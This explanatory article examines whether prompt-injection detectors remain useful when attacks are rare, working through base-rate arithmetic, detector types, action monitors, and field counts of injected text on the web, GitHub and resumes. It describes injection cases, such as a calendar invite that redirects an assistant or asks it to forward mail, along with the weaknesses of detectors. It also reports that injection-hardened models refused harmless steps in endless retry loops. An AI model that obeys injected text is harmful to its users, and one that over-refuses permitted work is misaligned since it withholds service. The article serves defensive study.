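# Can prompt-injection detectors work when attacks are rare?

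## What an injection detector does and how its errors are counted

Prompt injection is text that tries to make an AI system follow the instructions of the text's author instead of those of the system's user or operator. These systems run on large language models (LLMs), and many now work as agents, which call tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a database and read the text the tools return, called tool output. A prompt-injection detector is a program that scores a piece of text for signs of injection and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Harmless text far outnumbers attacks in ordinary use, so most of a detector's alarms may be false even if it scores well on tests.

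### How an instruction gets in

A prompt injection is direct when the attacker types it into the prompt, and indirect when it arrives in material that the system reads. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites as sources of indirect injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant what is on the calendar for Thursday. The assistant calls the calendar tool and finds an invitation from a stranger, which contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to end its reply with the word "pineapple". If the reply ends with "pineapple", the injection has worked, even though the stranger never had access to the assistant. An instruction to forward the user's mail could arrive the same way.

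Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) introduce *PromptShield*, a benchmark and a detector trained on it. They focus on indirect injection because they consider people chatting with a model unlikely to attack themselves. They also distinguish injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its safety training forbids. The calendar note contains no request for forbidden content, but whoever wrote it has no right to give the assistant orders.

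An LLM does not separate instructions from data. The application joins the user's message and whatever comes back from the calendar into one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. Databases can keep the two apart, so they have a proper remedy for SQL injection, an old flaw in which the contents of a web form end up running as a database command. A programmer can send the query and the user's input separately, and the database will then never execute the input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that LLMs offer no such separation.

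Applications put markers between the parts, but the model has to learn what the markers mean. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model represents a token by the same vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to data, so the model has to infer the token's role from context. Their design applies a fixed rotation to the vectors of all data tokens, which marks them as data from the model's first layer on. This cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

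Models learn rough cues instead of a firm boundary between the operator's instructions and the user's text. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data meant to teach it that the operator's instructions outrank the user's text. They then placed a sentence lifting the operator's restrictions either in the user's text, where the model should have ignored it, or among the operator's instructions, where the model should have followed it. The fine-tuned model refused the request that followed in 99.8% of cases when the sentence was in the user's text and 99.2% when it was among the operator's instructions. For the model without this training, the figures were 100% and 74%. The training had taught the model to resist a type of sentence wherever it appeared. A second model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),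 used position poorly, giving special weight to whatever came nearest the start of the prompt. When the researchers put general remarks ahead of the real task, its success against a test attack fell from 100% to below 50%.

These are small or old models, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that such training lowered the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini, but does not think a company can solve the problem permanently. This is why there is interest in a separate program that looks for injections.

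### Four kinds of detector

Detectors differ in how they decide and in what they read. The position of each follows from what it reads.

| Kind of detector | What it reads | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Signature matching | Incoming text, searched for fixed patterns | Between the tools (or the user) and the agent |
| Small trained classifier | Incoming text | Between the tools (or the user) and the agent |
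| Second language model as judge | Incoming text | Between the tools (or the user) and the agent |
| Action monitor | The agent's tool calls, often with the user's request | Between the agent and the tools it is about to use, or over the log afterwards |

A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a phrase, that triggers an alarm when it appears. Signature matching is fast, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes it as precise on known attack wordings, but it misses paraphrases. Gavish describes pattern-based blocking as a stopgap that Google can deploy faster than it can retrain a model.

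A small classifier learns from labelled examples to score text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for instance, has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, small enough to run on every item. Classifiers handle paraphrased attacks better than pattern matching does, but they have particular trouble with hard benign text, which is harmless text that resembles an attack, such as an article about prompt injection.

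A second, general-purpose language model can also judge whether a text contains an injected instruction. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which describes its own detector, gives Known-Answer Detection as an early example and DataSentinel as a successor that fine-tunes the judging model for the task. Such a judge usually takes longer per item than a small classifier. Because it is a language model reading hostile text, it can also be vulnerable to injection. *AgentWatcher* adds that existing detectors of incoming text become much less effective as the text grows longer.

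An action monitor reads the record of the agent's tool calls instead of screening incoming text. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) argue in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that a hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so the evidence should be in the calls. Some monitors are simple statistical models that count which tools the agent used. Others are LLMs that compare each call with what the user asked for.

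Products often combine these. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit from Meta with a trained classifier for incoming text, an LLM that audits the agent, and scanners that a developer can write as text patterns or as instructions to a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how detectors are placed in a programming agent. One scans tool output before it enters the agent's context and adds a warning for the agent if the content looks like an injection. Another, an LLM, checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the tool calls, because Anthropic strips out the tool output to keep injected text from reaching it directly. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Google's browser, where a classifier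 checks every page the agent sees and a separate model with no access to web content can veto a proposed action.

In the calendar example, the detector of incoming text would check the stranger's note. The action monitor would have nothing to check, because adding "pineapple" to a reply involves no tool call. If the note had asked for the user's mail instead, the monitor would compare a forwarding command with the user's request for Thursday's appointments, which is much easier than judging the wording of the note.

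Who runs the detector also matters. An application developer screens the queries of one application, while a model provider screening for all its customers also has to let through an enormous volume of ordinary chat, which Jacob and colleagues argue contains almost no injections.

### What intrusion detection has in common with it

Injection detection resembles intrusion detection, an older branch of computer security in which programs watch network traffic or computers' activity logs for signs of a break-in. Signature systems compare activity with patterns from known attacks, so they miss attacks that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly systems build a model of normal activity and flag departures from it, including harmless activity that happens to be new. Injection detectors use both methods. The phrase filters are signature systems, while Skynet, one of the action monitors that Abbasi and colleagues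 reviewed, is an anomaly system that learns from harmless sessions alone. Findings about intrusion detection are relevant to injection detection because both look for rare attacks among many harmless events and send their alarms to people with limited time. By 1999, Stefan Axelsson had shown that the rarity of attacks alone can make most of those alarms false.

The comparison is limited because network protocols have a formal grammar and natural language does not. A protocol's specification lays down which fields a message contains and which values they may take, so a program can establish that a message breaks the rules. A sentence asking to move the meeting to three o'clock is equally well formed whether it comes from the user, from a colleague writing to the user, or from a stranger trying to steer the assistant. Attacks can also be reworded endlessly, which is why David C warns against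 filters for known bad phrases. Signatures therefore work rather poorly for injection, but the arithmetic of rare events applies unchanged because it does not depend on what the items are.

### Counting errors

Suppose a detector has screened 1,000 items, of which 100 were attacks, with the following invented results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
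| Harmless items | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these counts:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of screened items that really are attacks: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Papers call it recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate. The other 20% make up the false-negative rate.
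- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: 180 of 900, or 20%. Papers call it the false-positive rate, and they call the remaining 80% specificity.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks: 80 of 260, or 31%.
- Accuracy is the share of all items on which the detector was right: 80 plus 720, out of 1,000, or 80%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, here 0.44.

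The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false. In this table, the false-alarm rate is 20%, but 69% of the alarms are false.

An item may be an email, a web page, a single tool call or a whole session, and a rate measured for one kind of item can't be used for another. Anthropic reports errors per action. Abbasi and colleagues score finished sessions, so each detection they count is a hijack found too late to prevent.

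The counts also depend on the threshold. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, the documentation for a commercial filter, describes a score from 1 to 99, where low numbers mean a likely attack. An operator who blocks everything below 20 stops only the most obvious attacks. Blocking everything below 50 catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate prompts. Each threshold has its own false-alarm rate and detection rate, and this pair is called an operating point.

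The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, called AUROC or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

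Nothing in this curve depends on how common attacks are. The detection rate is a fraction of the attacks alone and the false-alarm rate a fraction of the harmless items alone, so removing nine attacks in ten leaves the curve where it was, provided that the remaining attacks are of the same sort. Precision mixes the two groups. With base rate π, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

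If 10 of the 1,000 items are attacks instead of 100, the same detector flags 8 of the 10 attacks and 198 of the 990 harmless items. Precision drops from 31% to 3.9%. The AUROC doesn't change, and accuracy is still 80%, because the detector classifies 8 attacks and 792 harmless items correctly.

Accuracy stays exactly level here only because the detection rate and the share of harmless items correctly passed are both 80%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) has a similar example with 20 cases. When the number of positives drops from 10 to 5, accuracy stays at 0.6 but precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33. Accuracy equals πD + (1 − π)(1 − F), so as attacks become rarer it moves towards 1 − F, the share of harmless items passed. If a detector is better at passing harmless items than at catching attacks, its accuracy rises while its precision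 falls. A program that never flags anything is 90% accurate with 100 attacks in 1,000 items and 99% accurate with 10.

AUROC also summarises the whole range of false-alarm rates, including rates of 30% or 60% that no operator would accept. Two detectors with equal areas may differ greatly at the low rates where a deployed detector has to work, so Jacob and colleagues compare detectors at fixed, very low false-alarm rates. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer a curve that plots precision against detection rate, which, unlike AUROC, reflects how rare positives are. However, random guessing gives an area of 0.5 under this curve when half the items are positive and 0.09 when there is one positive for every ten negatives, so areas from tests with different mixes are not comparable.

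One simple action monitor that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions contained attacks, it would raise about twelve false alarms for every true one.

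## How rare attacks turn a small false-alarm rate into mostly false alarms

An alarm from the monitor is informative even though twelve are false for every true one. When 2% of sessions contain attacks, the odds that a given session contains one are 1 to 49. An alarm raises those odds about fourfold, to 1 to 12, but the session is still probably harmless. We can use Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, to calculate where the factor of four comes from and how large it would have to be for most alarms to be real.

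### The odds after an alarm

Let I mean that an item is injected and A that the detector raises an alarm, and read P(A | I) as the probability of A given I. The probability that both happen is the base rate times the detection rate, P(I) × P(A | I). It is also the probability of an alarm times the precision, P(A) × P(I | A). The two products are equal, so dividing both by P(A) gives Bayes' theorem:

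P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / P(A).

The probability that an item is an attack and raises an alarm is πD, and the probability that it is harmless and raises an alarm is (1 − π)F. P(A) is the sum of the two. Dividing πD by P(A) gives the earlier formula, precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The probability that a flagged item is harmless has the same denominator, with (1 − π)F above it. Dividing the first probability by the second removes the denominator:

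odds after an alarm = π / (1 − π) × D / F.

The first factor is the odds before the alarm. The second, D/F, is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag an attack than a harmless item. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% multiplies the odds by 90, whatever they were before. If one item in ten is an attack, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 10 to 1, and 91% of alarms are real. If one item in 50,000 is an attack, the same detector raises the odds to only 1 to 556.

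For at least half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate F can be at most πD / (1 − π), where π is the base rate of attacks and D is the detection rate. When attacks are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so the limit is about πD. If one item in 50,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack can flag at most about one in 50,000 harmless items. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate can be only one-ninth of that limit.

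Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) prove in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that, at a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the detection rate. Halving the false-alarm rate therefore raises precision as much as doubling the detection rate. But a detection rate of 70% can grow only 1.4-fold before it reaches 100%, while a false-alarm rate of 1% could in principle fall a thousandfold. The false-alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor when attacks are rare.

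Precision alone is a poor target, however. A detector that flags one attack in twenty and nothing else has 100% precision. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that precision is highest as the false-alarm rate approaches zero, even if the detection rate also approaches zero. They therefore plot detection rate against precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate.

### Axelsson's calculation

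Axelsson applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and extended it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is interpreting a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

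He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. The computers would write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of activity) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. That makes 20 records in 1,000,000, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. To count alarms, he grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events were intrusions, so the base rate stayed the same.

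With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer gets two true alarms and one false one a day, so precision is 66%. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, precision is still 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers precision far more, to about 2% even with perfect detection, because the officer then gets 100 false alarms a day.

At all these settings, an event that raises no alarm is very likely harmless, because 99.998% of all events are harmless. The share of unflagged events that are harmless is therefore, like accuracy, of little use for choosing between detectors.

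Axelsson compared his required false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with published tests. Several systems, including the anomaly detectors, had rates ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real. The best signature system in a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, came close to the requirement. However, that evaluation used simulated background traffic, and Axelsson suspected the traffic was too similar to the training data to trigger the false alarms that an unfamiliar network would.

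Cárdenas and colleagues give figures for another detector from the 1998 evaluation, built by a team from Columbia. The base rate in the test was 6.52 in 100,000. At a setting that balances the two kinds of error by an information-theoretic measure, the detector caught 67% of intrusions and flagged 0.0276% of harmless events. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 2,400, but the odds formula gives a precision of only about 14%.

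### A million tool outputs a day

An AI service could face the same base rate. Suppose it screens 1,000,000 tool outputs a day, 20 of which contain injections, and its detector catches 90% of those, or 18 a day.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | about 10,000 | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 18 | about 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | 18 | about 10 | 64% |

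Half of the alarms are real when the false-alarm rate is 0.0018%, or about one false alarm per 55,000 harmless outputs. A better detection rate barely helps at the top of the table. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, catching all 20 injected outputs would add only two true alarms, while the detector would still raise 10,000 false ones.

Researchers often compare injection detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which the field considers low. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks in areas such as email and banking. The best detector caught 82% of injected outputs at that rate. In the example service, it would raise about 16 true alarms a day and 10,000 false ones.

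Some of the detectors did better, flagging none of the 1,533 harmless outputs that Liu took from a second benchmark, τ-bench, which simulates customer service. But if errors are independent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also flag none of them about one time in five. A clean result on a test this size therefore doesn't rule out a 0.1% rate, which would produce a thousand false alarms a day in a system that checks a million harmless outputs a day.

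The odds formula can also convert a published precision to a different base rate. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of injection detectors, one classifier has a precision of 89% when 10% of items are attacks, 43% at 1% and 7% at 0.1%. All three figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 75, so the classifier's precision would be 0.15% at the example service's base rate.

### False alarms over a whole task

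An agent may read dozens of tool outputs in the course of one task, and a false alarm on any of them can interrupt it. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags at least one of its outputs, because the deployment then either withholds the output from the agent or stops to ask a person. If errors are independent, the probability that a harmless task of n outputs gets through is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, so the share of harmless tasks stopped is

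1 − (1 − F)ⁿ.

With 50 outputs per task, a false-alarm rate of 1% stops about 39% of harmless tasks, a rate of 0.1% stops about 5%, and a rate of 0.001% stops 0.05%. These shares don't depend on how common attacks are, so a service that is never attacked would lose the same share of harmless tasks.

Fifty outputs is a plausible number for a coding agent. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, reports a median of 23 tool calls per coding session. The average is 92 because a few sessions are very long, with one in ten having 148 calls or more. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one is 21% in the median session and 77% in a session of 148 calls. A single request within a session averages 8.9 calls, so the loss also depends on whether an alarm ends the request or the whole session.

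Errors are probably not independent, since outputs within a task tend to resemble one another. A detector that mistakes one bank statement for an attack is likely to make the same mistake with the next. This correlation concentrates false alarms in fewer tasks without changing their average number, which is half an alarm per task with 50 outputs and a rate of 1%. If the 50 outputs came in five batches of ten, and the detector treated all ten in a batch alike, it would stop 4.9% of harmless tasks, compared with 39% if errors were independent. If it treated all 50 alike, it would stop 1%.

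Liu's measurements include both the share of harmless outputs flagged and the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged output, which allows a rough check. Tasks averaged 3.5 outputs in AgentDojo and 2.3 in τ-bench. The third column of the table below shows the result of applying the independence formula to those averages.

| Detector and benchmark | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped if errors were independent | Tasks stopped as measured |
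|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 12% | 12% |
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30% | 71% | 69% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 30% | 71% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 32% | 74% | 54% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 67% | 92% | 80% |

Assuming that errors are independent predicts the first two rows well but overstates the share of tasks stopped in the others, by 20 percentage points for Prompt Guard 1. Part of the gap arises because tasks differ in length, which lowers the share stopped even when errors are independent. These tasks are short, and correlation between errors can make a bigger difference over 50 outputs than over three.

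Because false alarms are correlated, someone who works with hard benign text all day, such as a security researcher, may be stopped almost every time. Trying again may not help. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites experiments with models that developers had trained to resist injection. When such a model refused a harmless step, the software around it retried, the same text set off the same refusal, and the task never finished. The share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 13% to as much as 99%. These refusals came from the agent's own model, but a separate detector that gives identical text an identical score would cause the same loop.

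### Where the argument depends on assumptions

Axelsson assumed his base rate. He calls the probabilities subjective and asks for measurements to replace them. The base rate in the example service is also invented, and precision is very sensitive to it. With a detection rate of 90%, precision varies as follows.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.001% |
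|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.18% | 1.8% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 8% |

A detector that is useless when one input in 50,000 is an attack can be quite good when one in 100 is. For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against faked voices and video, recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. Cárdenas and colleagues note that attackers have some control over the base rate because they decide how often to attack.

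Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, dispute that attacks on networks are rare. They cite a day on which 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The scans produced about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. If a scan counts as an attack, most of that day's traffic was hostile.

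Whether a scan should count as an attack is a matter of local policy. McHugh's 2000 critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, notes that many operators deliberately ignore short scans because they are so frequent and seldom lead to anything serious. These operators still have to find the rare intrusion among everything else. Gates and Taylor themselves accept Axelsson's point about false alarms and criticise researchers for tolerating rates above 1%. Researchers who measure injected text will face the same problem of definition, since a prank hidden in a web page could count as an attack or as noise.

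An operator can also raise the base rate by screening fewer outputs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-stakes decisions. Suppose strangers can write to the sources of only 100,000 of the example service's 1,000,000 daily outputs, and all 20 injections are among these. Screening only those outputs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and precision rises from 1.8% to 15%. Critics of Axelsson made a similar point about networks: a system that first selects packets by protocol analyses far fewer cases and can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate on them. McHugh partly agrees, provided the first selection makes almost no mistakes. In the example service, an injection in a wrongly trusted source would go unscreened.

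This criticism is part of the larger problem of deciding what to count. DARPA had set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms, and McHugh asks the agency to specify what the 0.1% is a percentage of. He says the unit should be whatever body of data the detector uses to make one decision, which could be a packet for one system and a whole session for another. Axelsson concedes that his fixed event of ten records was a simplification, and that different detectors and intrusions call for different units.

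Records from one incident are not independent, so the results depend on whether we count outputs or sessions. Suppose the 1,000,000 outputs come from 20,000 sessions of 50 outputs each, and 20 of these sessions contain one injected output. The base rate per session is 1 in 1,000, fifty times the rate per output. But each session has 50 chances for a false alarm, so if errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per output becomes 39% per session, and the detector flags about 7,900 harmless sessions. Precision is 0.24%, only slightly better than the 0.18% for single outputs.

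The change is much larger if false alarms cluster. In the extreme case, the detector flags either every output of a harmless session or none, so it flags only 200 harmless sessions. Merging the alarms from each session would then raise precision to about 8%. That would help whoever checks the alarms, although eleven in twelve would still be false.

Clustering among the attacks has the opposite effect. If the 20 injected outputs were copies of one text in a single session, the detector would probably catch all of them or none. The service would then have one incident a day to find, and a count of 18 true alarms would greatly overstate what the detector had achieved.

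Axelsson argues that low precision matters even when alarms are few. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, his security officer gets about three alarms a day and has time to investigate each one, but with low precision the officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms, including the real ones. He supposed that an officer might tolerate half the alarms being false, and thought even this generous, because studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would have lost faith in the device by that point. He knew of no such experiments in intrusion detection, so his threshold of one half is a conjecture based on industrial plants.

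McHugh instead starts from the operator's workload. The organisers of the DARPA evaluation had set a limit of 100 events a day for an operator. In the example service, that limit allows 82 false alarms beside the 18 true ones, or a false-alarm rate of about 0.0082%. This is more than four times the rate at which half of the alarms are real. Unlike precision, workload also depends on volume. If the service doubles in size and the base rate stays the same, the operator has 200 alarms a day to check.

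If the detector blocks flagged outputs automatically and nobody reviews them, false alarms disrupt users' work instead of overloading or discouraging an operator. At a false-alarm rate of 0.0082% and 50 outputs per task, the service would wrongly stop about 80 of its 20,000 daily tasks. At a rate of 1%, it would wrongly stop nearly 8,000.

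## Estimating how common injected text is

The example service's base rate of 20 injections per million tool outputs is invented. In 2026, several research groups counted injections in real collections of web pages, software projects, job applications and add-ons for agents. They found rates ranging from one item in 3.3 million to about one in five. The rates vary partly because the channels really do differ and partly because each group chose to count different things.

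### What to count

The largest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (a host is one site's address, such as www.example.org). That is 10 injections and 8 affected pages per million pages, or 11 affected hosts per million hosts. The page and host rates are close only because affected hosts had an average of 34 affected pages each, while the average host had 48 pages in the collection.

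The unit of counting matters more in other collections. Agent skills are add-on packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task, and developers share them through public registries. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the security scanners that check these packages. On one registry, Skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of repositories contained a flagged skill, because a repository with many skills has more chances to include one. Grouping tool outputs into sessions raised the example service's base rate fiftyfold for the same reason.

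The right unit for calculating precision is whatever the detector scores in one decision, as McHugh argued for intrusion detection. It also helps to know how many separate sources the text comes from. Khodayari and colleagues prefer to count hosts when a site's operator has put the same text on every page, and pages when many different people have posted on one site, as with job advertisements.

The definition of an injection can change the base rate much more than the choice of unit does. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million items from GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, for text that the site hides from human readers but passes on to an agent. The items were mostly bug reports, proposed code changes and comments. About 3.4% had hidden text, nearly all of it innocuous, such as notes to human editors. The table below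 applies three narrower definitions and shows the precision of a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%.

| What counts | Items | Per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hidden text addressed to an AI | 2,281 | 16 | 0.14% |
| Attacks on someone else's agent | 43 | 0.3 | 0.003% |
| Attacks that one small model carried out in a replay | about 8 | 0.06 | 0.0005% |

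Two-thirds of the 2,281 texts were messages from a project to its own agents, for instance to mark a task as taken. Others told visiting agents to identify themselves, or set the language and tone of an AI reviewer. A project's note to its own agent is not a prompt injection, since it comes from the operator, but its wording can be the same as an attacker's. Before the final manual review, a language model labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 were. It also put 11 real attacks in another category.

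Counting only malicious text leaves out cases that an operator may care about. For example, a publisher may hide text in an article asking AI systems not to summarise it. The publisher is protecting its work, but an agent that complies disobeys a user who asked for a summary, so the text is an injection without being malicious in the usual sense. Counting only successful injections makes the base rate depend on the agent, so the rate would change whenever the operator switched models, even if the incoming text stayed the same.

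Estimating a rate also requires a denominator. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18 academic preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The author found them by searching for typical phrases, so they are proof that the practice exists but not a measure of how common it is.

### The public web

Khodayari and colleagues considered trained classifiers too expensive to run on a billion pages, so they used signatures instead. They collected known injection phrases and varied the verbs and objects to get a list of 3,963, which matched 20,350 pages on 999 hosts. They then grouped the matches by similar wording and placement, and reviewed them to remove tutorials, source code and news articles about injection. This left 9,676 pages containing instructions to an AI, on 285 hosts, or about 8 pages per million.

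The signatures therefore had a precision of about 48% by page and 29% by host. They wrongly matched 10,674 pages out of 1.2 billion, a false-alarm rate of about 0.0009%. Researchers often compare classifiers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is roughly a thousand times higher. The low rate explains how a crude method reached 48% precision on such rare targets. The detection rate is unknown because nobody has labelled the pages that matched no phrase, so the signatures could have missed most injections.

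The 48% is probably also too high, because the researchers counted every match in HTTP headers (the technical lines a server sends before a page) as genuine without reviewing it. These matches made up 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed injections. Reviewers confirmed only about 30% of the other matches.

Phrase matching did much worse on GitHub, where many people discuss prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list of 3,721 phrases on one month of items. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false, giving a precision of 6%. Of the false matches, 53 were ordinary English and 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack.

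The web count is a lower bound. The phrase search misses paraphrases, disguised text and text in most languages other than English, and it can't find instructions inside images. Common Crawl contains little content from behind logins, which includes most social media. A hostile site could also show its injection only to AI agents and serve the archive's crawler a clean page.

On the other hand, an agent may encounter fewer injections than the archive contains. An agent that receives only a page's text doesn't get the HTTP headers, which hold 45% of the confirmed cases. Khodayari and colleagues also found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains, where an agent may do much of its reading.

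Many confirmed cases are not malicious. The researchers classified the purposes of 15,387 injections, including some from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. An injection could have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
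| Exposing AI bots, for example in sign-up forms | 3,096 |
| Replacing the AI's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or hidden prompts | 13 |

The 13 extraction attempts were on 10 pages. Even if all 10 came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in 120 million. Strangers also rarely planted injections on other people's sites, the web equivalent of the malicious calendar invitation. Site operators wrote 81% of the Common Crawl injections themselves. Users posted only 220, in places such as forums and blog comments, on 127 pages, or about one page in 9 million.

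The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary of the page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), though small models reading plain text did so in 8% of runs. An agent with tools might behave differently, since this task tests only whether the injection changes what the model writes.

Nakibly and Babo give the web rate as 13 per million and compare it with their own figure of 16. They calculated the 13 by dividing the injections from all three sources by the number of Common Crawl addresses alone. The comparable figure for Common Crawl is 8 affected pages per million.

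Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for phrases common in prompt injections, used its Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place in its document, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, educational posts and security articles. This is consistent with the other study's 29% precision by host, but less so with its 48% by page. The genuine injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, but they didn't use the more advanced methods that security researchers had published.

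Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so we can't convert the increase into a rate. If the 8 pages per million rose by 32%, the precision of a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate would rise from 0.07% to just under 0.1%. The increase matters to anyone tracking attackers, but it barely affects whether such a detector is usable on web pages.

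### Job applications and skill registries

Job applicants have a direct incentive to influence an AI that screens resumes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Their detector looked for text that a computer can extract but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page, then used a language model to classify whether the hiding was deliberate. It flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1%. The researchers estimated the detector's precision at 86% from a manual check, so the share of resumes with deliberately hidden text would be nearer 0.9%, plus any the detector missed.

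More than 90% of the flagged resumes contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, meant to improve the applicant's score, but no instructions. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before screening with language models became common. Explicit instructions to the AI appeared in about 140 resumes, or 0.07% of the total. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate would have a precision of 48% if hidden keywords count as injections and 6% if they don't.

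General-purpose detectors detect the keywords poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 resumes, 1% of which contained hidden text. Prompt Guard caught 5% of the resumes with hidden text, and PromptArmor caught 7%. DataSentinel caught 87%, but only by flagging nearly every resume, and its precision of 0.9% was slightly worse than choosing at random. A keyword list looks like ordinary resume text, so a detector needs information about whether the text was hidden.

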